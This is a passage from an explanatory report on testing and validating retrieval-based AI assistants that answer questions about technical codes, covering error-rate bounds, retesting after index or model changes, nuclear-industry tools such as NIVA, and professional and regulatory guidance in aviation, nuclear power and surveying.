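The rule also applies to planted faults, so an assistant that finds all 60 could still miss up to 5% of similar faults. The approximation fails for very small tests, but a system can clearly pass those by luck. A search that misses the right clause half the time would still find it every time in about 6% of four-query tests.

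Rewordings of a question don't count as independent trials, because a model that misunderstands a clause will probably get several versions wrong. Thirty clauses with five wordings each produce 150 answers, but these may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Repeated runs of one question have the same limitation.

The upper bound on the error rate applies only to questions like those in the test, so a firm should calculate it from the random sample of real questions. The harder cases are for finding weaknesses, and the test needs enough questions of each kind. If 15 of 150 questions involve superseded editions and the system answers all 15 correctly, its error rate on such questions could still be as high as 18%.

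### What to retest after a change

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a firm can reuse a tool under DO-330 without requalifying it only if nothing relevant has changed, including the tool's version, its operating requirements and the environment in which it runs. If the tool itself has changed, the firm analyses the impact to decide which of the earlier evidence still holds. How easy that analysis is depends on the kind of change:

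| Change | What it can affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New or amended text in the index | Any search result, but usually few | Run every question through the search, then mark the answers whose prompts changed |
| New chunking or embedding model | Most search results | The whole search test, and the answers whose prompts changed |
| New fine-tuned weights | Any answer, including those about unrevised clauses | Every question, over several runs |
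| Different model from the provider | Any answer, and how well the model follows instructions | Every question, over several runs, and the prompt itself |

An index change is the easiest to analyse if the owner keeps good records. For every answer, the drone assistant stores the full prompt, the ordered list of chunks and the cited sources. It can also use exact search, which compares the question with every chunk and returns the same results each time. Approximate search is faster but may miss some chunks. After an update, software can compare the old and new prompts. If an amended clause changes the prompts for 12 of 300 test questions, an expert can mark those 12 answers in two hours instead of all 300 in 50.

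The comparison has to cover all the questions, even those about other clauses. BM25's word weights depend on the whole collection, so new text can change the order of results for those questions too.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so any answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. The firm therefore needs to repeat all the tests of the answers. It does not need to repeat the search tests if the embedding model and the index stay the same.

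When a provider replaces a model, the firm needs to repeat the same tests without being able to inspect what changed. Some providers offer both fixed, dated versions and a general name that they can redirect to a newer model. A firm that uses the general name may not notice that the model it tested has been replaced. It should use a dated version or an open-weight model, such as the gpt-oss-20B in the drone assistant, which stays the same as long as the firm keeps its copy.

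### What industry does in 2026

In August 2026 the startup Atomic Canyon launched an assistant of this kind, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), for all US commercial nuclear plants. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), three industry organisations helped develop and validate it: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute.

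NIVA combines retrieval with training. Its Knowledge Assistant answers questions from NRC guides and industry documents, and a second assistant searches records of operating experience. Atomic Canyon trained the search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). A separate product, Neutron, covers documents specific to one plant, such as its licensing basis. A plant that used only NIVA would therefore need another source for its code of record.

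Plants piloted NIVA for six months. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Neither Axios nor World Nuclear News gives an error rate for it. The Idaho study found that an Atomic Canyon search model did worse than simple word matching on questions about one licence application. NIVA's search may be much better by now, but a plant would have to test it on its own questions to find out.

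These plants use AI only for paperwork and advice. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that most of the 94 US reactors have accepted some form of AI. According to the report, NIVA and its rival Nuclearn "report to humans" and stay away from plant operations.

The drone assistant, from work supported by the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation, is still experimental. Immordino and colleagues argue that the software itself must leave final decisions to a human assessor, because a written policy isn't enough. The model tended to pick one definite answer in borderline cases, so they want the system to make it state the conditions its answer depends on. They also found that indicators for the same flight could rest on different assumptions, and recommend an automatic check that the indicators agree.

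Professional bodies in construction have begun to set rules for their members. The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers published a position statement on AI in autumn 2026, which it describes as supporting innovation while reinforcing professional accountability, human judgement and building safety.

Surveyors have firmer obligations under a professional standard on AI, which the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has applied to all members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026. Firms must keep a register of their AI systems, manage the risks and have policies on accountability and training, according to Building, a trade magazine. The standard covers AI outputs that materially affect a surveyor's service. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* describes a lease summary that misses how an unusual break clause affects the client.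 A test based only on ordinary leases wouldn't reveal that weakness.

### What regulators have published

Aviation authorities' rules for software tools are older than today's language models. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognised DO-330 in *AC 20-115C* (2013) and aligned its replacement circular with European guidance in 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed AI more directly in a 2024 concept paper. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), EASA's Level 1 systems assist a person and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and the level depends on what the system does and how much authority the user keeps. A lookup assistant would probably be Level 1, while an assistant that drafts findings could be either.

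The EASA paper also describes "learning assurance", a structured process for building confidence in a machine-learning system. A firm that rents a general-purpose model would struggle to follow this process because it had no control over the original training.

Nuclear regulators in the US, Britain and Canada published shared principles on AI in September 2024. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, written while their joint guidance was in preparation, quotes an industry researcher who expected AI at plants to keep a human overseer and have no role in safety-related functions.

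Some US officials seem willing to replace people in power plants with AI. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* interprets a Department of Energy scientist's talk at an IAEA symposium in December 2025 as support for doing so. The NRC, not the department, licenses commercial reactors.
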